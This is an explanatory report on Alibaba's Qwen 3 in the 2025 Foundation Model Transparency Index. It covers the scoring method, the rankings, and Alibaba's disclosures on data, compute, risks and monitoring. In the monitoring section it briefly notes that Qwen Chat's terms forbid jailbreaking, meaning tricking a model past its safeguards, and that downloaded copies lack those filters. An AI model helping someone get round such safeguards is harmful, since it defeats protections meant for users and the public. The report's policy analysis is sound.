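# Alibaba's Qwen 3 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

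## How the index works and where Alibaba ranked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each AI company on how much it tells the public about its flagship foundation model. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The third edition, published in December 2025, was the first to include Chinese companies. Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 for Qwen 3 and ranked tenth of thirteen companies.

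Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Many Qwen models, including Qwen 3, have "open weights", meaning that Alibaba publishes their trained parameters for anyone to download. By August 2026 the family included more than 460 open models, with over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Figures from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, show more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang's *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026). Qwen 3 is no longer Alibaba's latest model. The company unveiled its largest model so far in August 2026, according to CNA's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), so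 the 26 points describe what it had disclosed about a model from 2025.

Two Stanford centers, the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), produce the index with the MIT Media Lab and a technology policy center at Princeton (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A board of five scholars, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, advises on the design. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) present the method and results in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They disclose that the Stanford centers have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies they scored, and state that these ties did not affect the results. IBM came first by a wide margin, so it is fair to ask whether they did. The team publishes its evidence and reasoning for every point it gave or withheld, so readers can check the scores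 themselves.

### Three editions and a new set of criteria

The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten companies. The team scored each one using public information and let the companies object. The average score was 37, and the best scores, between 47 and 54, "aren't worth crowing about", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the same 100 criteria but asked companies to write their own transparency reports, addressing each criterion in turn. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Much of that rise came from companies using the reports to disclose information they had never made public, on an average of 16.6 criteria each.

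The team then rewrote most of the criteria. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are old ones that the team modified, split or merged, and 9 are unchanged. Many became stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model can do, and "text generation" might pass. Now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the last phase of development. To get credit for a reproducible test, it has to release the code and prompts. A few criteria became more lenient. Wan and colleagues now ask for the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and on some questions they give the point to a company that lacks a figure but names the supplier that has it.

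Scores from 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare because both the criteria and the set of companies changed. The average fell from 58 to 40.69, and the team announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), but the averages alone don't establish a decline. The nine companies that also took part in 2024 averaged 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered the overall average. Better evidence for a decline comes from companies that stopped answering much the same question. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

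Alibaba has no earlier score to compare with its 26. Comparing its score with the 2023 average of 37 doesn't make sense either, because the 2023 questions were easier.

### How a company earns a point

Each of the 100 criteria, which the team calls indicators, is a yes-or-no question worth one point. It comes with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and with a model answer. The indicators fall into three domains:

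- Upstream (34 indicators) is about what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money.
- Model (30) covers the model's properties, its capabilities and risks, and the way the company released it.
- Downstream (36) deals with use after release, including who uses the model, what the rules are and how the company handles incidents.

All indicators count equally, so a subject's weight in the total score depends on how many indicators cover it. Twelve cover how the company acquired its data, nine cover computing power, five cover risks, and five cover mitigations, the measures a developer takes during training to reduce those risks. A company could do badly on all ten risk and mitigation indicators and still rank near the top, so readers who care mostly about safety may want to check those scores separately.

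The index also awards points for disclosure, not good conduct. One indicator covers "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against outsiders who test a model in good faith. A company gets the point if it describes such a promise or states plainly that it makes none. It gets no point if it says nothing or answers only in part, because the index doesn't give half points.

Two members of the team independently scored every indicator for every company, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was about 85% in each of the two earlier editions, and two people awarding points at random, at the rate of the final scores, would agree about 52% of the time. Both scorers used the same file of evidence, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the file was complete. The scorers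 disagreed on more than ten indicators per company on average, so a gap of one or two points between neighbors in the ranking probably means little.

### Where the evidence on Qwen 3 came from

Completeness matters more for Alibaba than for most companies because Alibaba did not submit its own report. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports. It then chose six others it considered too important to omit, including Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leading Chinese developers, and wrote their reports itself. For these six, it returned to the 2023 method and searched the companies' public websites, code repositories, research papers, model cards (short fact sheets about models), and regulatory filings. For documents in Chinese, a Chinese-speaking author marked the passages relevant to each indicator.

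An AI agent searched in parallel. The team built it on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, one of the companies being assessed. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches, restricted to sites the team had specified for each company, and read any PDF it found there. It returned its evidence, a list of what was missing and a provisional score. The team used the evidence but ignored the scores. People checked each finding because the agent often returned material that looked relevant but wasn't.

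For five of the six companies the agent turned up extra information on more indicators than the team did. Alibaba was the exception. There the team found more on 16 indicators and the agent found more on another 16. The two were good at different things:

| Domain | Indicators where the team found more on Alibaba | Indicators where the agent found more on Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 8 | 0 |
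| Model | 3 | 2 |
| Downstream | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts are deep in a few long documents, which a person reads better, while downstream facts are spread across many web pages. Each search covered gaps in the other. On nearly a third of the indicators, one search alone would have produced less evidence, and a third search might well have found more. More evidence does not necessarily mean more points. The agent found extra downstream material on 14 indicators, but Alibaba still scored only 8 downstream points.

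A team based in the United States that searches Google in English may miss what a Chinese company publishes in Chinese, and wrongly record the information as undisclosed. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index acknowledges that this may explain some of the gap between American and other companies "despite our best efforts", but says that a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

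Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which lists the evidence for each indicator, partly supports the reply. It cites Chinese-language help pages from Alibaba's cloud business and an article from the state broadcaster CCTV. Alibaba earned one point, for commitments to government, by taking part in a Chinese set of AI safety commitments that an English-only search could easily have missed. But for the rules on use, the report relies on the terms of Qwen Chat and Alibaba Cloud's international website, and it cites no Chinese-language terms for users in China. The objection therefore still has some force downstream but little upstream, where most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's English-language technical report on Qwen 3.

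Some indicators may also be based on Western institutions, a problem that more searching would not fix. Wan and colleagues give the example of government oversight, which in China may happen through channels that the indicator does not cover.

### The ranking

The table gives the final scores, with the flagship models as Stanford CRFM (2025) lists them. The thirteen totals average 40.69.

| Rank | Company | Headquarters | Flagship model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
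|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| 2 | Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba-1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| 4 | Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| 5 | Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| 6 | Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| 7 | OpenAI | US | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
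| 8 | DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| 9 | Meta | US | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| 10 | Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| 11 | Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| 12 | Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| 12 | xAI | US | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

Alibaba's rank looks fairly solid. It scored five points below Meta and eight above Mistral, so a few different judgment calls in the scoring would not have changed its rank much.

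Alibaba ranked low even though it releases open weights. The five companies with open weights score higher on average than the eight without, 50 against 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, average about 30. Stanford HAI warns against equating open weights with openness in general, because downloadable weights let outsiders run and examine a model but do not reveal how much computing power went into it, what risks the developer tested for or how people use it.

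Alibaba's 26 points are spread unevenly over the three domains.

| Domain | Alibaba | Median of the 13 companies | Mean of the 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 6 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Model (30) | 12 | 13 | 13.8 |
| Downstream (36) | 8 | 18 | 17.8 |

Alibaba's upstream score is exactly in the middle of the field, mostly because companies disclose so little there. Its model score is one point below the middle. Its downstream score is ten points below the middle, and the lowest downstream score any company got was 7. The downstream domain accounts for about two thirds of Alibaba's gap from the overall average. The language objection is also strongest there, so part of the shortfall could be an artifact of the search, though probably not all ten points.

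### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the national averages

DeepSeek, the other Chinese company in the index, has the same score as Alibaba on 88 of the 100 indicators. Midjourney and xAI also match on 88, and no two companies match on more. Alibaba and DeepSeek both earned the point on 23 indicators and both missed it on 65. Alibaba alone earned three points: one for explaining how it numbers and retires model versions, and two for protections it offers to outside developers and to business customers. DeepSeek alone earned nine, including three for facts about computing power, which puts it six points ahead of Alibaba.

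Alibaba and DeepSeek match on 88 indicators partly because both have low scores and so share many zeros. Alibaba also matches xAI, an American company, on 84. Shared points are a better measure of similarity. DeepSeek has 23 of Alibaba's 26 points, while Meta, which also publishes its weights and has nearly the same total as DeepSeek, has only 16 of them. The two Chinese companies therefore seem to disclose the same kinds of things, in addition to both disclosing little. IBM, for comparison, has all 26 of Alibaba's points and 69 more.

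The two Chinese companies average 29, and the nine American companies average 43, or 36.5 without IBM, whose much higher score raises the average. Wan and colleagues report these numbers but say that their data cannot support detailed conclusions about individual countries. Their chart compares American companies with all others so that each group has at least four members.

They are right to be careful, because the 7.5-point gap is sensitive to which companies are included. Without Writer and IBM, the American average drops to 31.4, about two points above the Chinese average. Who wrote the reports also matters. The index team wrote them for both Chinese companies and for Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI, and those three American companies average just under 25, which is lower than the average for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

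The team also approached three other Chinese developers. Zhipu AI did not answer, 01.AI and Baidu declined, and none received a score. US companies' scores range from 14 to 95, and nobody knows whether Chinese companies vary as much. If one more Chinese company had scored as high as AI21 Labs, the Chinese average would have been 41, which is above the 36.5 it was compared with instead of below it.

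## What Alibaba disclosed about data, compute and the model

Half of Alibaba's 26 points come from the first 46 indicators. It earned 7 of the 12 points for model information, access and capabilities, but only 6 of the 34 points for the upstream indicators, which cover the training data, computing power and other resources used to build Qwen 3.

| Subdomain | Alibaba's score | What earned the points |
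|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 2 of 12 | Sources and purposes of synthetic data |
| Data processing | 0 of 3 | |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | Size of the data |
| Compute | 1 of 9 | Provider of the computing power |
| Methods | 2 of 3 | Training stages and their objectives |
| Other resources | 0 of 2 | |
| Model information | 3 of 4 | Basic properties, detailed architecture, models it derives from |
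| Model access | 2 of 4 | Open weights, agent protocols |
| Capabilities | 2 of 4 | List of capabilities trained for, test results |

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is the source for nine of these 13 points. The other four are based on a help page, a configuration file, the published weights and a code repository.

### How the rules decide

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. This earned the point for data size, which requires a company to give the size to one significant figure, separately for text, images and other kinds of data. Qwen 3 handles only text, so one figure was enough. The total fits the stages in the technical report: over 30 trillion tokens of general training, about 5 trillion with more science and code, then hundreds of billions from long documents. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM,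 Meta and Writer earned this point.

Alibaba names all 119 languages and dialects in Qwen 3's training data, from English to Tok Pisin, but did not earn the index's point for languages. To earn it, a company has to give the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and explain how it identified the languages. The index's example of a passing answer names only four languages, with English at 80%. The shares are more useful than the names because without them, readers can't tell whether Welsh, for example, makes up a noticeable part of the data or only a few thousand pages.

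Alibaba also describes some of its data processing. It used one model to extract the text from PDF files and another to clean up the result. It labeled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to filter the data and choose the mix. But it doesn't explain what it filtered out, where it set the cutoffs or how it cleaned ordinary web text. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba no points on the three processing indicators, which require a company to disclose all its methods, the purpose of each and how it carried them out. An index with half points might have given some credit for the account of the PDF files.

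The labels also suggest that Alibaba has more information than it published. It labeled 30 trillion tokens by subject, so it can presumably calculate how much of its data is code or science, but it did not earn the index's point for disclosing this either.

Some decisions were more lenient. Alibaba earned the point for naming its compute provider because a help page describes Qwen as "independently developed by Alibaba Cloud". That sentence identifies the developer, and the team inferred that the same company supplied the machines, which is reasonable because Alibaba Cloud sells computing power. The team also counted two stages of post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, although the technical report describes four for the large models. Alibaba deserves the point for disclosing the stages either way.

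### Where the training data came from

Alibaba earned both of its data acquisition points for synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. It used Qwen2.5-Math to generate mathematics, Qwen2.5-Coder to generate code, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write candidate solutions to problems. In total it generated trillions of tokens, including textbooks, questions with answers and code, but it doesn't say exactly how many or what share of the 36 trillion tokens was synthetic.

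These generators are all Alibaba's own models, so naming them carries little risk. Naming the books and websites in the data could invite copyright claims, and Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure across the industry. Alibaba disclosed much less about everything it took from other people:

- **Public datasets:** It names none.
- **Web crawling:** It gives neither the name of a crawler, the program that collects web pages, nor a way to opt out. Website owners therefore don't know what to block.
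- **Licensed data:** The broadcaster CCTV reported in February 2025 on what appears to be a data deal between Alibaba and China Media Group, CCTV's parent. Alibaba's own documents on Qwen 3 don't mention licensed data. Only IBM earned the point for naming its sources.
- **User data:** The privacy policy of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, lets the company use "de-identified user content" to improve its models. Alibaba doesn't disclose whether its other products contribute data.
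- **Human annotators:** People checked answers to problems that QwQ-32B consistently failed to solve. Alibaba doesn't disclose who employed them, what instructions they had, where they worked or what they earned.

Alibaba could have earned some of these points with little effort. A company can earn the point for payments to data owners by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point for annotators' working conditions by stating that it doesn't know what they are.

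### Computing power, energy and cost

Alibaba earned only one point on compute, for the provider. It did not disclose how much computing power it used, on what chips or for how long, and it gave no figures for energy, carbon emissions or water. The technical report gives one comparison, that training a small model to imitate a larger one took a tenth of the processor hours of the full four-stage method. This is useful to engineers but doesn't reveal the total for the flagship model.

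Outsiders can estimate part of the missing compute total. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. For the largest Qwen 3 model, with 22 billion active parameters, this gives about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate leaves out failed runs and experiments, and converting it into energy use requires knowing the hardware.

Google argues that if it disclosed its compute, competitors could combine the figure with other facts to work out its methods. This argument is weaker for Alibaba, which has already published its parameter and token counts.

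DeepSeek did clearly better than Alibaba on compute, earning four of the nine points for disclosing the duration of training, the hardware, the provider and how it divided computing power among its teams. Neither Chinese company disclosed anything about environmental impact, nor did eight of the other eleven companies.

Alibaba did not disclose the cost of Qwen 3. Only IBM and Writer gave cost figures for their models. IBM reported a total of $10 million for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Writer reported $7–8 million. Alibaba also received no points for an organization chart or for training code, which only IBM released.

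### The model and its test results

Alibaba is far more open about the finished model. Qwen 3 comes in eight sizes. The largest has 235 billion parameters and is a "mixture of experts", which means that each layer has many specialized parts, here 128, and uses only 8 of them for each token. A public configuration file describes the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Alibaba also says which smaller models it trained to imitate the larger ones. It missed only one point on model information, for not providing a speed test on specified hardware, which only IBM and Writer did.

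Alibaba earned points for access by releasing open weights and documenting how Qwen 3 connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic. It provides working examples, while some companies only name the protocols they support. Alibaba did not earn the point for free research access through its paid service, though it could have done so by stating that it offers none. It also gave no numbers on users with special access.

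Alibaba lists the capabilities it trained for, such as reasoning and tool use, and publishes test results for them. Outsiders cannot repeat several of these tests because they use in-house question sets that Alibaba hasn't released. Only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for reproducible tests.

No company earned the point for disclosing how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model. Overlap matters because a model that has seen the questions in training may remember the answers. Alibaba reported the overlap for Qwen 2, an earlier generation, but not for Qwen 3. According to the technical report, the largest Qwen 3 model beat DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 tests before post-training. Without the overlap figures, readers can't tell how much of that lead comes from having seen the questions in training.

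### Why open weights help so little on data

The table compares Alibaba with five other companies in the six subdomains for which Wan and colleagues chart every company's score. It gives the scores in points, converted from percentages.

| Subdomain (indicators) | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Google | OpenAI | IBM | Mean of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3.7 |
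| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Compute (9) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Model access (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

Open weights make the biggest difference to scores for model information. All five companies that publish their weights earned at least three of the four points. Of the eight that don't, Writer earned three, Anthropic earned one, and the other six, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, earned none. Only the five with open weights earned the point for a detailed architecture, probably because people need to know a model's architecture to run its weights.

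People can run Qwen 3 without knowing what it was trained on, and the weights contain no readable list of sources. Google, which keeps its weights closed, earned twice as many points for data acquisition as Alibaba.

Alibaba still did better upstream than several closed developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But Alibaba's lead comes mostly from its technical report. Meta, which published the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report, no longer disclosed the training stages and objectives it had described in 2024. IBM, which earned all 34 upstream points, shows that a company can publish both its weights and the facts about its data.

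### What Alibaba has published about its 2026 models

Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases since Qwen 3. It kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed while releasing smaller models openly, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights within about a week, Quartz (2026) reported. It released them, but the downloadable version handles only text, while the full service can also read images, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Large commercial users must also meet extra license conditions.

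Qwen4-Max, launched on November 16, 2026, is closed again. Alibaba did disclose its size (also 2.4 trillion parameters), its mixture-of-experts design and its input types (text, images and video), according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

If the index scored Qwen4-Max by the 2025 rules, Alibaba would lose the point for open weights. It would probably also lose the point for detailed architecture, because the evidence for Qwen 3 was the configuration file published with the weights. The point for basic properties looks safer, since Alibaba has already given most of the facts. The larger risk is to the nine points that depend on the Qwen 3 technical report, including those for data size, synthetic data and training stages. Alibaba could keep those points without releasing the weights if it published a similar report for Qwen4-Max.

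Mistral is a discouraging precedent. The index scored an open Mistral model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and the company's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero. But the criteria had also changed and Mistral had stopped writing its own transparency report, so closing the weights can't explain the whole drop.

Alibaba disclosed little new information about data and compute. Stan reports that Alibaba publicly said it removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks and kept data for defensive work. This describes only one filtering decision, far less than the full list the index asks for.

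Chief executive Eddie Wu said in November that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Wu also presented plans for three generations of these chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). To earn the hardware point, Alibaba would have to disclose both the type and the number of chips for the model in question.

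### The training-data summary required in the EU

The EU's AI Act may force more disclosure. It requires developers of general-purpose models, roughly what the index calls foundation models, to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. The template covers public and private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and data processing (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

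The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older models, including Qwen 3. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max came out after August 2, 2025, so they need summaries now if Alibaba offers them in the EU.

The same goes for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, argues that its license is what matters under the AI Act. An open license can exempt a developer from some of the Act's other duties, but all providers must supply the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

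It is unclear whether Alibaba has published a summary using the template. There is no central register, as Maynard points out, so it is hard to prove that a summary doesn't exist. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. By August 7 there were 39, and about 20 models still lacked one, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80.

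Alibaba has published its own, shorter statement, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, last updated on January 4, 2026. It covers the Qwen models and the Wan models, which generate images and video. It lists four kinds of data: public internet content, private data from partners, work by labeling services and paid contractors, and synthetic data. This is about as detailed as the index's model answer on acquisition methods, so it might earn the point that Alibaba missed for Qwen 3. But the statement doesn't follow the EU template. It names no public dataset, partner or crawler, gives no amounts, and doesn't mention user data, although Qwen Chat's privacy policy allows Alibaba to use it.

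A completed EU template would fill many of these gaps, and the index team designed its data indicators to match it. But AI Accountability Lab gave most of the summaries published so far a C for transparency and found that they generally lacked detail, so Alibaba could publish one and still miss many of the index's points on data.

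## What Alibaba disclosed about risks, safety practice and use

Alibaba's total was low almost entirely because of the last 54 of the 100 indicators, which cover risks, safety practice, release and use. It scored 13 points on these, while the thirteen companies averaged 27. On the first 46 indicators it also scored 13, about one point below the average.

| Subdomain | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mean of 13 | What earned Alibaba's points |
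|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | |
| Model mitigations (5) | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | |
| Release (8) | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | Versioning, change log, roadmap, distribution channels, terms of use |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | |
| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | |
| Model behavior policy (4) | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | Intended style of answers, visible reasoning |
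| Downstream mitigations (5) | 2 | 0 | 3.8 | Content moderation service, enterprise controls |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Permitted users, permitted uses, enforcement |
| Accountability (3) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | Chinese safety commitments |

Wan and colleagues report that four of the 13 points went to every company. These were for a change log, terms of use, rules on who may use the model, and rules on what they may use it for.

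### Risks and mitigations

Alibaba earned none of the ten points for risks and mitigations. The index team invented an example of a passing answer for each indicator, and most of these are only a sentence or two long.

| Indicator | What a company has to disclose | Gist of the example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Every risk it considered | Five risks, from misinformation to bioweapons design |
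| Risk evaluation | Measured results for most of those risks, at release | Attacks succeed 10% of the time for cybersecurity |
| Reproducible risk evaluation | Open-source code and prompts for the tests | A link to a repository |
| Testing before release | Which independent organizations tested the model, on what terms and for what payment | The evaluator METR, unpaid and free to publish |
| Contracted evaluators | How many parties it hired to evaluate risks | Two nonprofits, five contractors, 20 researchers |
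| Mitigation list | Every measure it took in post-training | Two training methods |
| Mitigations matched to risks | Which risk each measure addresses | One method, aimed at five risks |
| Effect of mitigations | Risk results before and after | Cybersecurity attacks fall from 56% to 10% |
| Reproducible mitigation tests | Open-source code and prompts for the tests | A link to a repository |
| Protection against theft | How it stops people from copying the weights without permission | Encrypted storage and monthly audits of staff access |

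The scorers checked the technical report, Hugging Face and GitHub, and recorded "No information provided" for all ten indicators. For the first, they added that Alibaba makes "scattered references to general safety considerations" but gives no systematic list, according to Stanford CRFM.

Some of the ten points are very hard to earn. No company made its mitigation tests reproducible, and only IBM made its risk tests reproducible. Theft protection matters less for Qwen 3 than for a closed model because anyone can download the weights, but AI21 Labs and IBM also publish their weights, and both earned that point.

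Alibaba could easily have earned other points. DeepSeek earned two of them with brief disclosures. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the point for a risk taxonomy was mainly for a web page that lists hallucination (false statements presented as fact), privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The point for a mitigation list was for one passage in the DeepSeek-R1 paper about using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make answers harmless as well as helpful.

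The scorers also cited DeepSeek's terms of use as evidence of the risks it considered. Alibaba's terms for Qwen Chat have a similar list of forbidden content, but the scorers did not count it as a risk taxonomy. This seems defensible, because DeepSeek also has a page explicitly about the risks of its models, and rules for users don't show what risks a developer considered when it built a model. Still, the decision was probably harder than "No information provided" suggests.

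Alibaba also did some relevant work that it never presented as safety work. To reduce hallucination, it rewarded Qwen 3 for answering accurately from retrieved documents. It also built an in-house test of whether the model notices false premises in questions. The index counts unreliability as a risk, so Alibaba had described one risk, one measure against it and one way to test for it. But the criteria require complete lists, and covering only hallucination falls far short of that.

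The next table compares Alibaba with other developers, in points. It includes monitoring after release, where the pattern is similar.

| Company | Risks (5) | Mitigations (5) | Post-deployment monitoring (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 7 |

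Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI are the only companies with no points in any of the three columns. Midjourney and xAI are American, so nationality does not explain the zeros well. OpenAI discloses less than Alibaba about its data and its model but far more about risks.

Nine companies disclosed a risk taxonomy, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published measured risk evaluations at release. IBM reported only scores for seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. These scores were for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the one in the ranking. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI showed how well their mitigations worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose them to lawsuits.

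The lack of risk results is arguably more serious for an open model, because people who run Qwen 3 on their own computers don't have the filters of Alibaba's online services. They have to decide which safeguards to add without any risk measurements from Alibaba.

### Release

Alibaba didn't disclose risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would delay or change a release. DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI didn't either, but seven other companies did. To earn the index's point for risk thresholds, a company has to explain which harms it scores, how it scores them and what result would trigger action. Alibaba also didn't describe the stages of Qwen 3's release, such as internal trials or early access for selected customers.

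Alibaba narrowly missed a third point, for disclosing the numerical precision at which each distribution channel runs the model. Lower precision saves money but can change the model's answers. Alibaba publishes Qwen 3 for download at several precisions but doesn't disclose which one its own cloud service uses. DeepSeek earned the point by disclosing the precision its own service uses.

Alibaba did better on practical information for customers. It gives 30 days' notice before it retires a dated version of a model and three months for a main version, and it emails people who used the model in the previous three months. DeepSeek dates its versions but doesn't explain how it retires them, so it didn't earn the point for this. Alibaba also earned two points that DeepSeek didn't, for mitigations offered to outside developers and to enterprises. Alibaba's evidence for all three points comes from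 its cloud business, whose corporate customers want this information.

The scorers were generous in giving Alibaba the point for a roadmap. They cited a planned app, a $53 billion investment in cloud computing and AI, and promises about QwQ, a separate line of reasoning models. One of the promised models was already out. The scorers were just as lenient with DeepSeek, Alibaba's closest rival, which earned the same point for telling readers to "look forward to multimodal support".

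### Who uses Qwen 3

Alibaba earned none of the 12 points for usage data and impact, although it publishes many adoption figures. By the time the index team gathered its evidence, Alibaba had announced 300 million downloads of Qwen models, more than 90,000 enterprise deployments, and 200 million users in China for Quark, an assistant app that runs on Qwen 3. It had also named customers, including Xiaomi and AstraZeneca, and announced a partnership with the government of Sarawak in Malaysia.

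These figures are good for publicity but don't provide the information the index covers: queries per month, the split between consumers and businesses, use by country, and the five largest products, customers and government contracts. A download count doesn't show whether or how often people used the model. Alibaba can't observe what people do with copies on their own machines, but it could report on use of Qwen Chat and its cloud service.

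Other companies also scored poorly on usage data, where the average was 25%, and none gave detailed figures for the amount of use. But Writer earned all five points and IBM four, partly by disclosing which information they lack.

Alibaba's privacy policy allows Alibaba Cloud to keep data for legitimate business needs, but it doesn't specify whether a deletion request also removes the data from future training. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found the same omission at Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI.

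### Monitoring and outside testers

The seven monitoring indicators cover how a company learns about problems after release and what it tells the public. The scorers found no bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) at Alibaba, no process for responsibly disclosing flaws, no safe harbor for researchers, no procedure for reporting security or misuse incidents, and no evaluations coordinated with a government. Users of Qwen Chat can rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but Alibaba missed the point for user feedback because it doesn't publish a summary of that feedback.

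The terms of Qwen Chat forbid users from testing its security without authorization, "jailbreaking" it (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) or entering prompts meant to get around its controls. A researcher who finds a flaw this way has broken the terms and has no promise of protection. However, Alibaba released the model's weights for download under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not restrict use, so researchers can freely attack their own copy. They can study the model this way, but not the filters Alibaba adds in its own products.

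The scorers also found no body that reviews models before release and no whistleblower protection policy, so readers can't tell who at Alibaba could stop a dangerous release or what would happen to an employee who reported one.

### Rules, filters and visible reasoning

Qwen 3 earned two points for model behavior. One was for showing its reasoning text before its final answer, which helps outsiders check how the model reached that answer. The other was for a single sentence in the technical report about training for helpfulness, engagement and style. Alibaba didn't publish a list of what the model should refuse to do, or the model's default system prompt, which is the set of instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. DeepSeek earned the system prompt point with a one-line example in its developer documentation.

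Alibaba offers outside developers a paid moderation service that screens text, images, audio and video for material such as pornography, terrorism and abuse. This service counts toward the indicator on protection against people who try to manipulate the model. The scorers also credited protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, which keeps a server running but doesn't make the model safer. Alibaba earned the enterprise point mostly for data protection, such as private networks, encryption and support for European and American privacy rules.

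Alibaba missed three points in this area. It doesn't explain how it protects its own products from manipulation, and it gives developers no guide to responsible use. It has a tool that identifies AI-generated images, but the scorers couldn't tell whether any tool detects text from Qwen 3.

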